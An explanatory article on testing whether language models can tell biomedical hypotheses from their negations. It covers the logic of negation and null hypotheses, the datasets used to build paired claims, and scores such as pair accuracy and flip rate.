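# Can language models tell a scientific hypothesis from its negation? Tests with paired original and negated claims

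## What it means to tell a hypothesis from its negation

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People now use these programs to answer medical questions, check statements against papers and steer automated research, all of which involve judging whether a scientific statement is true. One basic way to test that ability is to give the model both a statement and its negation.

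"Hydroxychloroquine reduces mortality in patients hospitalised with Covid-19" and "Hydroxychloroquine does not reduce mortality in patients hospitalised with Covid-19" are a hypothesis and its negation, so exactly one of them is true. A model that understood both would accept one and reject the other, even if it was wrong about the drug. If it gave the hypothesis a 20% probability, it would give the negation 80%. A model that also knew the literature would accept the negation. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, pooled 26 randomised trials with 10,012 patients, about two-thirds of whom were in two large hospital trials. The odds of death were 11% higher with hydroxychloroquine than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 20% higher).

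### Terms

A hypothesis is a testable statement about the world whose truth may not yet be known. A claim is any statement a model is asked to judge, including hypotheses and published findings. Researchers often use "hypothesis" more loosely. *From Philosophy to NLU*, a 2025 survey by Wu and Rajtmajer, found computer scientists using the word for untested claims, research ideas and whole research proposals. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, the "hypothesis" is the sentence being judged, which can be a textbook fact about sound waves.

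The negation of a claim is the statement that is true exactly when the claim is false. Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something, and a negation cue is a word or prefix that marks a denial, such as "not", "no", "without" or "un-". A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. The hydroxychloroquine sentences are a minimal pair for polarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), Aristotle already described an affirmation and its negation as formally identical apart from the negative particle.

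Adding a cue does not always produce the negation, though. "Chris is unhappy" contains a cue, but it is a stronger claim than "Chris is not happy", because Chris may be neither happy nor unhappy. Adding a cue to a sentence with a word like "all" can also make it ambiguous. The negation of "All patients responded" is "Not all patients responded", but "All patients didn't respond" can mean either that or that no patients responded. A sentence can also deny something without a cue. For example, "The tumour persisted" denies that the tumour disappeared.

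### The negation and the opposite claim

"Hydroxychloroquine increases mortality" is not the negation of "Hydroxychloroquine reduces mortality". It is an opposite claim, one that cannot be true together with the original although both can be false. Philosophers call a claim and its negation contradictories, and a claim and its opposite contraries. The logician Peter Geach pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) recounts, that a proposition has only one contradictory, however many ways there are to word it, but can have several contraries that differ in meaning. For a drug X and its effect on deaths, the possibilities are these:

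| True effect of X | "X reduces mortality" | "X does not reduce mortality" | "X increases mortality" | "X has no effect on mortality" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer deaths | true | false | false | false |
| No change | false | true | false | true |
| More deaths | false | true | true | false |

Hydroxychloroquine belongs in the bottom row, as do encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeat. *The Future of Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* describes trials in which these two drugs raised mortality in patients who had had a heart attack. The claim "Flecainide does not reduce mortality after a heart attack" is true of the patients in those trials because the drug increased their mortality.

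Ordinary readers may not take such a sentence so literally. People tend to strengthen a denial into something like an opposite. For example, "I don't like him" usually conveys dislike, although strictly it also covers indifference. Someone who hears "does not reduce mortality" as "makes no difference to mortality" could reject the sentence for hydroxychloroquine and still be right about the drug. A model trained on human text could do the same. If it answers "false" and adds that the drug raises mortality, it probably noticed the "not" but read the sentence as a narrower statement than the test intends.

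The same strengthening affects general statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people understand "Beavers don't eat cheese" as a statement about beavers in general, although the logical negation of "Beavers eat cheese" requires only that the generalization be false. Medical claims are often general statements too, and their truth can depend on which patients they cover. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the steroid dexamethasone cut 28-day mortality by about a third in Covid-19 patients on invasive ventilation and by about a fifth in those who needed supplemental oxygen, but did not reduce it in patients who needed no oxygen. A reader could therefore accept both "Dexamethasone reduces mortality in Covid-19" and "Dexamethasone does not reduce mortality in Covid-19" by having different patients in mind for each. The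 second sentence negates the first only if both name the same group of patients.

### The negation and the null hypothesis

Biomedical researchers have a standard way to deny a hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. It is the assumption a significance test starts from, nearly always that there is no effect. The test produces a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true.

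If θ is the true effect of drug X on mortality, negative when fewer patients die, then "X reduces mortality" means θ < 0, and its negation means θ ≥ 0. The usual null hypothesis, θ = 0, is only one case of the negation, which also includes drugs that increase mortality. For hydroxychloroquine, the interval that Axfors and colleagues report excludes "no effect" and lies on the side of higher mortality, so their data count against the null hypothesis but in favour of the negation. The negation and the null hypothesis are the same only when the claim has no direction, such as "X changes mortality", which means θ ≠ 0.

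A study that fails to find an effect establishes neither the null hypothesis nor the negation. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the p-value assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also measure how likely that is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to detect a real one, or it can be ambiguous.

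Showing that there is no meaningful difference requires a different test from the ordinary test for a difference. Halsey illustrates this with invented data on the heart rate of red deer when walking and when rutting. The ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which is inconclusive. The researcher has decided in advance that a difference under 10 beats per minute does not matter, and so runs two further tests, one against a difference of 10 beats or more upwards (p = 0.003) and one against a difference of 10 or more downwards (p = 0.01). Both differences are rejected, so the researcher can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In a second version of the example, the downward test gives p = 0.437. A meaningful difference then remains possible, and the researcher needs more data to resolve the question, although many researchers would report "no difference" based on the 0.245.

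Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten journals, all of which discussed a non-significant finding, and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as the absence of an effect. That estimate is for psychology, and medicine may differ. Marking "X does not reduce Y" as true because one trial found no significant effect is the same mistake, and a model that does not label the claim true may be right.

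### How to read a verdict from a model

The simplest way to test whether a model can tell a hypothesis from its negation is to ask it to write "true" or "false" for each. A written answer is also what users see, but it is the same whether the model barely favours "true" or is certain of it.

A tester can instead ask for a probability. Hinks (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, shows models a sequence of experimental results from published biology and asks how likely a given hypothesis is to be true. Without special training, the open and frontier models tested were systematically underconfident. Their Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false) were about as good as those from giving every hypothesis the same probability, equal to the overall share that turn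 out true. A stated probability is still text that the model writes, and it may not match the computation behind it.

The remaining way goes to that computation. Before a model produces each word or word fragment, it computes a score for every item in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, so the difference between two logits gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

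ℓ("true") − ℓ("false") = ln [ P("true") / P("false") ]

When the logit difference between "true" and "false" is 0, the two words are equally likely to come next. At +2, "true" is about 7.4 times as likely as "false". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to compare answers to unfinished sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Unlike a written answer, a logit difference can show a change too small to alter the model's chosen word.

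These readings can disagree about the same model. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored small chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Gemma-7b-Inst got 30.2% right by the probability of its first word and 50.8% by its written answer, whereas Mistral-7b-Inst got 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-word scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-following models go on to write. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), however, the probabilities that models gave to sentences separated plausible events from implausible ones, while most ways of asking in words did no better than chance for most models. That paper scored whole sentences rather than the first word of an answer, so its results only partly conflict with the other two. All three papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the gaps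 is weak evidence about current models. The choice of reading still matters, particularly for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because a score taken before the reasoning can miss any change the reasoning makes to the answer.

### Why one correct verdict shows little

A model that answers "true" to "Dexamethasone reduces mortality in ventilated Covid-19 patients" is correct, but its answer may reflect only familiarity with the topic, because "dexamethasone", "Covid-19" and "mortality" occur together in many texts that report a success. The negated claim, "Dexamethasone does not reduce mortality in ventilated Covid-19 patients", contains the same three words, so a model that relies on them answers "true" again. Only this second answer shows that the model has not told the claim from its negation. Zhou and colleagues found a similar error when models completed "An animal that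 cannot fly is a" with "bird".

Results on a single pair can also mislead. A model that accepts every affirmative sentence and rejects every negated one judges both dexamethasone claims correctly, because the affirmative claim is true. The same model gets both hydroxychloroquine claims wrong, because the affirmative claim is false.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a model answers "false" to "Hydroxychloroquine does not reduce mortality in patients hospitalised with Covid-19". The answer is wrong, but the model could have reached it in several ways.

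- The model does not know the fact. Perhaps it leans on texts from the spring of 2020, when, as Axfors and colleagues recount, the drug had emergency authorisation in the United States. It believes that the drug works and, quite properly, rejects the denial.
- The model does not register the denial. It judges the sentence as if the "not" were missing, and rejects that.
- The model registers the denial but answers wrongly. The "not" moves its scores towards "true", too weakly to overcome a strong pull towards "false" for anything that links this drug with survival.

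Testing the same model on the affirmative sentence separates ignorance from the other two explanations. A model that has the fact wrong answers "true" to the affirmative sentence, so its two answers are consistent but both wrong. A model that missed the "not", or gave it too little weight, answers "false" to both sentences.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) build this check into their scoring in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They ask questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", keep only those that the model answers correctly, and then ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Both had just given the right answer, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the repetition. The study's six open models also repeated their original answers more often when they had been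 more confident in them. The check is weaker for true-or-false claims, because a model that knows nothing about a drug will still guess right, and pass the check, half the time.

When a model answers "false" to both a claim and its negation, the "not" may have had no effect, or too small an effect to change the answer. A tester can distinguish these cases by comparing the model's logits for "true" and "false". Suppose the logit of "true" minus that of "false" is −3 for the affirmative hydroxychloroquine sentence. If the difference is also −3 for the negated sentence, the "not" had no effect. If it is −0.5, the odds against "true" have fallen from about 20 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, but the model still answers "false". Almost any change of wording moves the logits a little, so the tester has to measure how often they move in the right direction over many pairs.

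Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect), including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models preferred the right completion on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones, where chance is 50%. Yet the logit difference, the gap between a model's scores for the two completions, moved in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. The models therefore nearly always responded to the negation but still got about half of the negated prompts wrong. Whether the same holds for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 is an open question, since Yoon and colleagues could examine the internals of open models only.

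## How pairs of original and negated biomedical claims are built

A paired test needs claims whose truth the tester already knows, and an exact negation of each. Few biomedical datasets offer both. Researchers built most of the existing ones for fact-checking, where a model reads a claim and a paper's abstract and decides whether the abstract supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Fact-checking needs false claims as well as true ones, and altering a true claim is an easy way to get a false one, but the altered claim doesn't have to be an exact negation of the original.

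### Writing negations by hand

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims that many later datasets imitate. They started from citation sentences, in which one paper reports what another paper found. Students and experts rewrote these sentences as short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Papers usually cite their sources correctly, so this step produced hardly any claims that the cited abstract refutes. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negations of some of the claims. Annotators then checked claims they had not written against the cited abstracts, and labelled 556 as supported, 337 as refuted and 516 as lacking enough information.

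The expert avoided "not" and similar words because a model could learn that sentences containing them are usually refuted. The expert also skipped claims that only such words could negate. Most of the edits reverse the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia" (microerythrocytes are unusually small red blood cells). The second sentence is the opposite of the first rather than its strict negation, because both are false if the count makes no difference. This isn't a problem in SciFact, since an abstract that supports the first sentence also refutes the second, but it would be in a paired test with a false original, where "raises vulnerability" isn't necessarily true just because "protects" is false.

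### Swapping one biomedical term for another

Hand-writing is slow, and Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, automated it with a method called Knowledge Base Informed Negations, or KBIN. It works as follows:

1. A program finds the biomedical terms in a claim and looks each one up in UMLS, a large catalogue that merges many medical vocabularies.
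2. For each term it collects the neighbouring concepts of the same type, such as other clinical drugs, and keeps the 20 closest in meaning.
3. It puts each of these into the claim in place of the original term, trying out the concept's various names, and uses the language model GPT-2 to keep the most natural-sounding version.
4. A second model, trained on natural language inference, picks the version that it scores as most contradictory to the original.

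Sometimes the method replaces a verb, and the result is close to what a person would write. For example, "prevents" became "accelerates" in "Tonic signaling from the SCFV prevents constitutive stimulation". Usually, though, the method replaces a noun. Replacing "aspirin" with "clopidogrel" in "Aspirin lowers the risk of stroke" gives a claim about a different drug, which is not the opposite of the original because both can be true.

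Wright and colleagues asked annotators to compare 100 KBIN outputs with their originals. Given the original, 15 were definitely false, 75 might be true, 3 were definitely true and 7 were too garbled to judge. Two older methods produced only 1 and 10 definitely false outputs. Wright and colleagues also used KBIN outputs as "refuted" examples to train a fact-checking model. Its F1 score on SciFact was about 71, against 78 for the same model trained on SciFact's hand-written claims. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of the right ones it finds, and has a maximum of 100. Training evidently works even with many wrong labels, but a paired test doesn't, because a model that accepts both sentences in a pair is correct if both are true.

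### Asking a model to negate the claim

A newer method is to have a language model rewrite the claims. In *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-13B-chat a claim from a research paper, eight examples and the instruction that "the negations must be strong negations that are surely false". They suggested changing the results or methods in the claim. Asking for strong negations steers the model away from exact ones, since an exact negation is usually the weakest statement that contradicts the original. If the original claim is "reduces mortality", then "doubles mortality" is a stronger denial than "does not reduce mortality".

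One refuted claim in the dataset is that AdaBERT, a compressed language model, "achieves inferior performance", runs 12.7 to 29.3 times slower and has 11.5 to 17 times more parameters. The original presumably reported good performance, a speed-up and a smaller size, and the rewrite reversed all three. The evidence shown beside the claim concerns pairs of words in a different experiment and does not mention AdaBERT. Kumar and colleagues also made refuted claims by pairing a true claim with the wrong paper, which may be what happened here. However, an unrelated paper does not refute a claim, because it contains no evidence about it. Their other two methods were to change the numbers in a claim and to swap terms as KBIN does.

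Four annotators with a computer science background rated a sample of 100 claims from the full set of more than 100,000. They judged whether each claim was fluent, made a single point, could stand alone and was faithful to its source. These ratings don't show whether a refuted claim is the negation of its original.

### Deriving claims from trial registers and databases

Claims can also come from structured records, which already contain the result. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, built CliniFact from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers file their trials' plans and results. For trials with two groups of patients, they filled in a template with the treatment, the comparison treatment, the type of statistical test and the main outcome. One claim about pain after surgery compares two ways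 to numb a joint: "Nerve Block is Superior or Other to Periarticular Injection". "Superior or Other" is a category in the register, and adding "not" to it would produce a sentence that nobody could judge, so anyone building pairs has to reword the claim before negating it.

Zhang and colleagues labelled a claim "evidence" in relation to the abstract that reports the trial if any of the trial's analyses of the outcome gave p < 0.05, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They used "not enough information" for abstracts that only give background to the trial. As described, the rule does not check which treatment did better, so a trial in which the new treatment was significantly worse could also count as evidence for that treatment. Reviewers revised the labels of the 394 test items by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 80% of cases. The unrevised training labels probably contain errors at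 a similar rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. Llama3-70B got 34.3% right without special training and 53.6% after training on CliniFact. BioBERT, a far smaller model that only classifies text, reached 80.2% after the same training. However, 227 of the 394 test items are labeled "not enough information", so a program that always gave this answer would have scored 57.6%, more than any text-generating model in the comparison. For models without special training, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words "TRUE", "FALSE" and "NONE" instead of reading a written answer, which can badly mismeasure the accuracy of chat models.

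*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes a related dataset, CIViC-Fact. Each claim combines fields from a database of cancer mutations, such as the mutation, the disease and the therapy. The claim's label comes from the direction of the evidence, which the database's curators recorded.

In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) built the TruthHypo benchmark from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things) of relations extracted from biomedical papers. To imitate new discoveries, they selected links that appeared only in papers from 2024 on and in more than one paper. They then asked models trained on knowledge from before 2024 to predict the relation between two things. For a chemical and a gene, for example, the possible answers are a positive correlation, a negative correlation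 and "no relation". The benchmark has 2,024 questions, and the right answer to 674 of them is "no relation".

GPT-4o chose the right relation in 61.8% of cases from memory and in 67.0% when it also received related papers and links from the graph. Xiong and colleagues observed that models are better at predicting that a link exists than at predicting which kind it is. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because two-thirds of the chemical–gene questions have a link, so a model that always predicted one would get an F1 score of 80.0. Llama-3.1-8B got 80.2 and GPT-4o got 80.7 from memory.

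TruthHypo's positive and negative correlations can be paired as opposite claims. Its "no relation" label means only that the database has no link between the two entities, perhaps because nobody has looked for one. The label therefore doesn't show that both claims are false, and a tester can't rely on it to mark "Chemical X does not affect gene Y" as true.

### From a published finding to a clean pair

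One of the trials in CliniFact, CSPS 2, compared cilostazol with aspirin in patients who had already had a stroke. According to its abstract, cilostazol seems to be non-inferior to aspirin for preventing another stroke, might be superior, and was associated with fewer bleeds.

That sentence contains three claims, so its negation would be true if any one of them were false. Whoever builds the pairs should therefore separate them. The claim about bleeding is the simplest, but "Cilostazol reduces bleeding" would misstate it. Cilostazol was compared with aspirin, and a drug can cause less bleeding than aspirin but more than no drug at all.

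The pair-builder also has to decide whether the claim is about the trial or about the drug in general. An abstract can settle what happened in the trial. Settling what the drug does in general takes all the relevant studies, which is why Wadden and colleagues labelled claims only in relation to particular abstracts. The narrower choice gives this pair:

- In the CSPS 2 trial, patients given cilostazol had fewer haemorrhagic events than patients given aspirin.
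- In the CSPS 2 trial, patients given cilostazol did not have fewer haemorrhagic events than patients given aspirin.

The cilostazol group could have had fewer events, the same number, or more. The first sentence is true if the group had fewer, and the second is true otherwise, so exactly one of them is true whatever the result. The abstract supports the first sentence and refutes the second.

The claim of non-inferiority is harder to negate. Non-inferior means not worse by more than a margin researchers set in advance. If d is the extra risk of stroke with cilostazol and m is the margin, "non-inferior" means d < m, and its negation is d ≥ m. "Cilostazol is inferior to aspirin" would ordinarily mean d > 0, so this claim and the original are both true when d lies between 0 and m. The proper negation is "Cilostazol is worse than aspirin by at least the margin", which contains no negation cue.

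### What spoils a pair

A "not" can end up in the wrong place. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) describes a test set of sentences in which the negation covers only a part, such as "Not the first time that they pulled that off", where "not" applies to "the first time" and they did pull it off. A program that negates the first verb it finds would turn "Patients who received cilostazol had fewer bleeds" into "Patients who did not receive cilostazol had fewer bleeds", which reverses the comparison between the same two groups. Other sentences become ambiguous when negated. "The patients did not recover because of the drug" can mean that the drug kept them ill or that they recovered for some other reason.

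Hedged claims, which are common in medical abstracts, are especially hard to negate. "Drug X may reduce mortality" and "Drug X may not reduce mortality" are both reasonable beliefs about an untested drug. The negation of the first is "Drug X cannot reduce mortality", which evidence can rarely establish. Catalán Gris and Gerdes ran into this problem in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, a 2026 workshop paper that tested GPT-5.2 on claims about grammar. One supposedly false claim was that certain ways of adding emphasis in Spanish, English and German "appear related on a superficial level". GPT-5.2 did not reject it and commented that such a vague statement is hard to falsify, which seems fair given how the claim was worded.

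Words such as "all" and "usually" make a claim hard to negate, because a simple edit can produce a negated version that is false even when the original is also false. Catalán Gris and Gerdes used a rule-based program to negate 235 claims and corrected seven of the results by hand. One of their examples is that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, "all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject". The negated version drops "all" and states that intransitive verbs do not combine with such a subject. If only half of them did, the original would be false, and most readers would call the negated version false too. The same edit would turn "All patients with the mutation respond" into "Patients with the mutation do not respond".

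Opposite claims often enter a dataset because the instructions allow them. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark based on meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), includes a prompt for a "negated/opposite version" of a conclusion, which a model can satisfy with either a negation or an opposite. Catalán Gris and Gerdes used opposites deliberately, because exact negations of loose generalizations tend to be trivial or sound unnatural, and because an opposite claim can be written without the telltale "not". These are good reasons if the aim is to test whether a model recognises falsehoods. But "X raises blood pressure" and "X lowers blood pressure" may both be false, because X may have no effect, so a model that rejects both has not shown whether it can handle negation.

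Finally, two claims that look like a claim and its negation can both be true when they describe different patients (like the dexamethasone claims) or different places. Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, give an example about colistin, an antibiotic of last resort. One claim is that a certain concentration cut-off correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units. The other is that the same cut-off misclassifies 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. Both could be true because the two studies differ in the local strains and in how the laboratories used the test.

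Hossain and colleagues collected 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts and labelled each pair with the kind of conflict and up to 13 possible explanations, including population, geography, disease subtype and laboratory method. Most of the labels came from language models, mainly a small version of Qwen2.5. When a model from another family labelled some of the pairs, its labels matched the existing ones 64% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels are too unreliable to show how common such conflicts are, but the colistin example shows why a tester should not build pairs by matching papers that disagree. Editing a single claim, and naming the same patients and setting in both versions, avoids the problem.

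### The label of the negation

Even a well-formed pair needs the right labels. If a text refutes a claim, it supports the negation, and the reverse also holds. If a text leaves a claim unproven, it leaves the negation unproven as well. An opposite claim does not follow these rules:

| Label of the claim | Label of its negation | Possible labels of an opposite claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
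| Refuted | Supported | Supported, refuted or unproven |
| Unproven | Unproven | Refuted or unproven |

Datasets are most prone to errors in the unproven row. In the nerve-block trial from CliniFact, average pain on the day after surgery was 2.9 with the nerve block and 3.0 with the injection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.8 points in favour of the nerve block to 0.6 points against it, with p = 0.76. The trial showed neither that the nerve block is better nor that it is no better, so the right label for both claims is "inconclusive".

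Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the text-generating models blur this distinction, because the models had to answer "FALSE" if the abstract gave "negative or inconclusive support". Given an inconclusive abstract, a model that followed this rule would answer "FALSE" both to "The nerve block is better than the injection" and to "The nerve block is not better than the injection". Someone who reused the instructions for a paired test would then mistake these answers for a failure to understand "not".

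A tester can leave out unproven claims, or offer "unproven" as a third answer and expect it for both claims in the pair. Sometimes the tester can instead make a claim precise enough for the evidence to settle it. The interval in the nerve-block trial excludes an advantage of a full point, so the trial refutes "The nerve block lowers average pain by at least one point more than the injection" at the usual 95% level and supports its negation. If the tester asks for probabilities instead of labels, unproven claims cause no difficulty, since the two probabilities should add up to 100% whether or not the evidence settles the claim.

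### Checking the finished pairs

A test should word each negation in more than one way, because a model may handle some negation cues better than others. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs dramatically depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as "not". For a drug claim, a tester could use "The drug does not reduce mortality", "It is false that the drug reduces mortality" and "The drug produces no reduction in mortality". If a model fails on only one of these, the wording is probably the cause. Explicit cues do not necessarily make the task easier. In a test by Catalán Gris and Gerdes, GPT-5.2 judged 70.2% of claims correctly when the false ones used a simple "not" and 72.1% when they were contradictions without negation words. That difference is too small to mean much given the size of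 the set.

Another useful control is a double negation, which adds negation cues but keeps the meaning. In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite statements from four collections, including NLI4CT, a clinical trial benchmark that has contradictory edits of its own. GPT-4o added one negation in each "flip" edit, which had to reverse the label, and two in each "maintain" edit, which had to keep the label the same.

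One of the clinical statements is that infections "were not the most common adverse events" in a trial. The trial's records list two infections and one case each of pain, muscle weakness and breathlessness, so the statement is false. Its negation, "It is not the case that infections were not the most common adverse events", would be true. A model that reverses its answer whenever a statement contains "not" gets a flip edit right but can fail on a maintain edit. Failing on a maintain edit is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because people also find double negations hard to read.

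Nananukul and colleagues searched the new statements for expected keywords, confirmed with two smaller models that they were harder than the originals, and audited 100 statements per collection by hand. The hand audit matters most because a keyword search finds a "not" even when it is in the wrong place, and a mislabeled statement also appears hard in the model test.

However, human checkers need to know what to look for. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the negated questions in their set of 105,048 examples were grammatical, had only one reading and kept the original meaning apart from the negation. For true-or-false claims, a checker can reject a pair if there is any situation in which both sentences are true or both are false. This test takes little medical knowledge and would have caught the microerythrocyte example and most of the KBIN outputs. Checking the labels takes more medical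 knowledge, as CliniFact's 20% revision rate suggests.

The last check looks for giveaways in style. A tester trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the claim alone and hopes it does poorly. On SciFact, which has three possible labels, Wadden and colleagues got 44.5% accuracy, compared with about 41% for always answering "supported". They took this as some reassurance that the hand-written negations contain no obvious giveaways. Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment two years later and scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most common label. They concluded that SciFact probably does contain giveaways, although pretraining may also have given the model some information about the claims' subject matter.

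Catalán Gris and Gerdes ran the check on 88 of their grammar claims, with 22 in each combination of true or false and with or without a negative word. Their best classifier reached 51.2%, where chance is 50%, and they concluded that style does not reveal whether a claim is true. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because a true accuracy of 60% could easily show up as 51% with 88 claims. They had also balanced the sample so that negative words were equally common in true and false claims, which removed the most obvious clue. Only 50 of the full set of 470 claims contain a negative word, and the check does not show whether those 50 are evenly split between true and false.

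Classifiers trained on one part of a dataset can also do well on another part because the same papers appear in both. In an earlier version of BioDivergence, 93.6% of the test pairs shared at least one abstract with the training pairs. After Hossain and colleagues separated the training papers from the test papers, their trained model's F1 score for recognising conflicts due to context fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

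A dataset can pass the style check even if its pairs are bad. Wright and colleagues found that a classifier trained on KBIN claims alone did little better than chance on SciFact, and took this as a sign that KBIN introduces few wording cues that reveal a claim's label. But if three-quarters of the "refuted" claims might be true, their labels are largely noise, and a classifier would learn little from them even if such cues were present.

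## How paired tests are scored and which shortcuts they expose

Suppose a tester has 100 exact pairs with correct labels, and a model marks each of the 200 sentences true or false. The simplest score is the share of sentences it marks correctly. Models that treat negation in different ways can get the same share, so a paired test also needs scores that consider both sentences in a pair together.

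### Scores for true-or-false answers

- Accuracy by polarity is the share of affirmative sentences that the model judges correctly, and separately the share of negated sentences.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model judges both members correctly.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the two members opposite verdicts, right or wrong.

Exactly one member of each pair is true. A model that gives both members the same verdict therefore gets one of them right, and a model that gives opposite verdicts gets both right or both wrong. It follows that:

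pair accuracy = accuracy on all sentences − ½ × (1 − flip rate)

With an accuracy of 80% and a flip rate of 68%, for example, pair accuracy is 80 − 16 = 64%. The formula lets readers calculate pair accuracy when a study reports only accuracy and flip rate. It doesn't hold for opposite claims or for tests that allow a third answer such as "unproven".

The flip rate's big advantage is that it needs no labels, so a tester can measure it on hypotheses that nobody has tested yet.

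### Four imaginary responders

Let the affirmative claim be true in 50 of the 100 pairs and false in the other 50, and imagine four models.

- The topic matcher goes by how familiar the subject sounds. It accepts 90% of the true originals and 90% of their negations, and 10% of the false originals and 10% of their negations. Its two verdicts on a pair are independent of each other.
- The "not" rejecter rejects every sentence that contains "not" and accepts the rest.
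- The consistent model is right about 80% of the facts and wrong about the others, and always gives a negation the opposite verdict.
- The careless model has a 20% chance of error on each sentence, independently of the other member of the pair.

On average they would score as follows:

| Responder | Affirmative sentences right | Negated sentences right | All sentences right | Pair accuracy | Flip rate |
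| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic matcher | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| "Not" rejecter | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Consistent model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Careless model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% | 68% |

The topic matcher gets a pair right only when it happens to accept the true claim and reject the false one, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. It gets both claims wrong in another 9% of pairs. The careless model gets both claims right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

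Accuracy on all sentences can't distinguish the consistent model from the careless one, and the flip rate can't distinguish it from the model that rejects sentences containing "not". A high flip rate shows only that a model treats the two sentences differently, but a low one shows that it makes errors, because giving the same verdict to a claim and its exact negation is always a mistake.

Pair accuracy separates all four here, but interpreting it requires a baseline. Tossing a coin for each sentence gives a pair accuracy of 25%. A model that knows none of the facts but always gives the opposite answer for the negation gets 50%, the same as the model that rejects every sentence containing "not".

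Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculated the range of possible pair accuracies for a given accuracy. A model that gets 160 of 200 sentences right must get at least 60 of the 100 pairs right and can get at most 80. The consistent model is at the top of this range, and the careless model gets the number of pairs expected if its errors were scattered at random. The paper proposes a score called relative consistency, which is the probability that the same number of correct answers, scattered at random, would produce no more correct pairs than the model did.

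Relative consistency can rank models differently from pair accuracy. In one of their examples, a model that gets 130 sentences and 45 pairs right has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model that gets 150 sentences and 55 pairs right has 37%. If the correct answers were scattered at random, the first model would get about 42 pairs right and the second about 56. The second model is more useful, but it shows less sign of treating the members of a pair as related.

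Johnson and Marasović applied the score to *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading test that includes passages with a negation and versions without it. The "large" version of UnifiedQA-v2 answered 67.1% of questions and 42.4% of these pairs correctly, for a relative consistency of 10%. The bigger 3B version answered 76.8% of questions and 60.7% of pairs correctly, for a relative consistency of 89%. These models are old and small, but their results show that part of a rise in pair accuracy can come from a rise in overall accuracy.

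With only 100 pairs, a pair accuracy of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. The tester should calculate that margin from the number of pairs rather than sentences, because a model's two answers to a pair are related.

### Why a test needs false originals

The model that rejects every sentence containing "not" would have got every pair right if all 100 originals had been true, and none if all had been false. A tester can easily end up with only true originals by collecting established scientific findings and negating them. Wadden and colleagues had a similar problem when their citation sentences produced hardly any false claims.

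The remedy is to cross truth with polarity, so that affirmative and negated sentences are each true half the time. Insulin lowers blood sugar and glucagon raises it, which gives a simple crossed set:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin | "Insulin lowers blood sugar" (true) | "Insulin does not lower blood sugar" (false) |
| Glucagon | "Glucagon lowers blood sugar" (false) | "Glucagon does not lower blood sugar" (true) |

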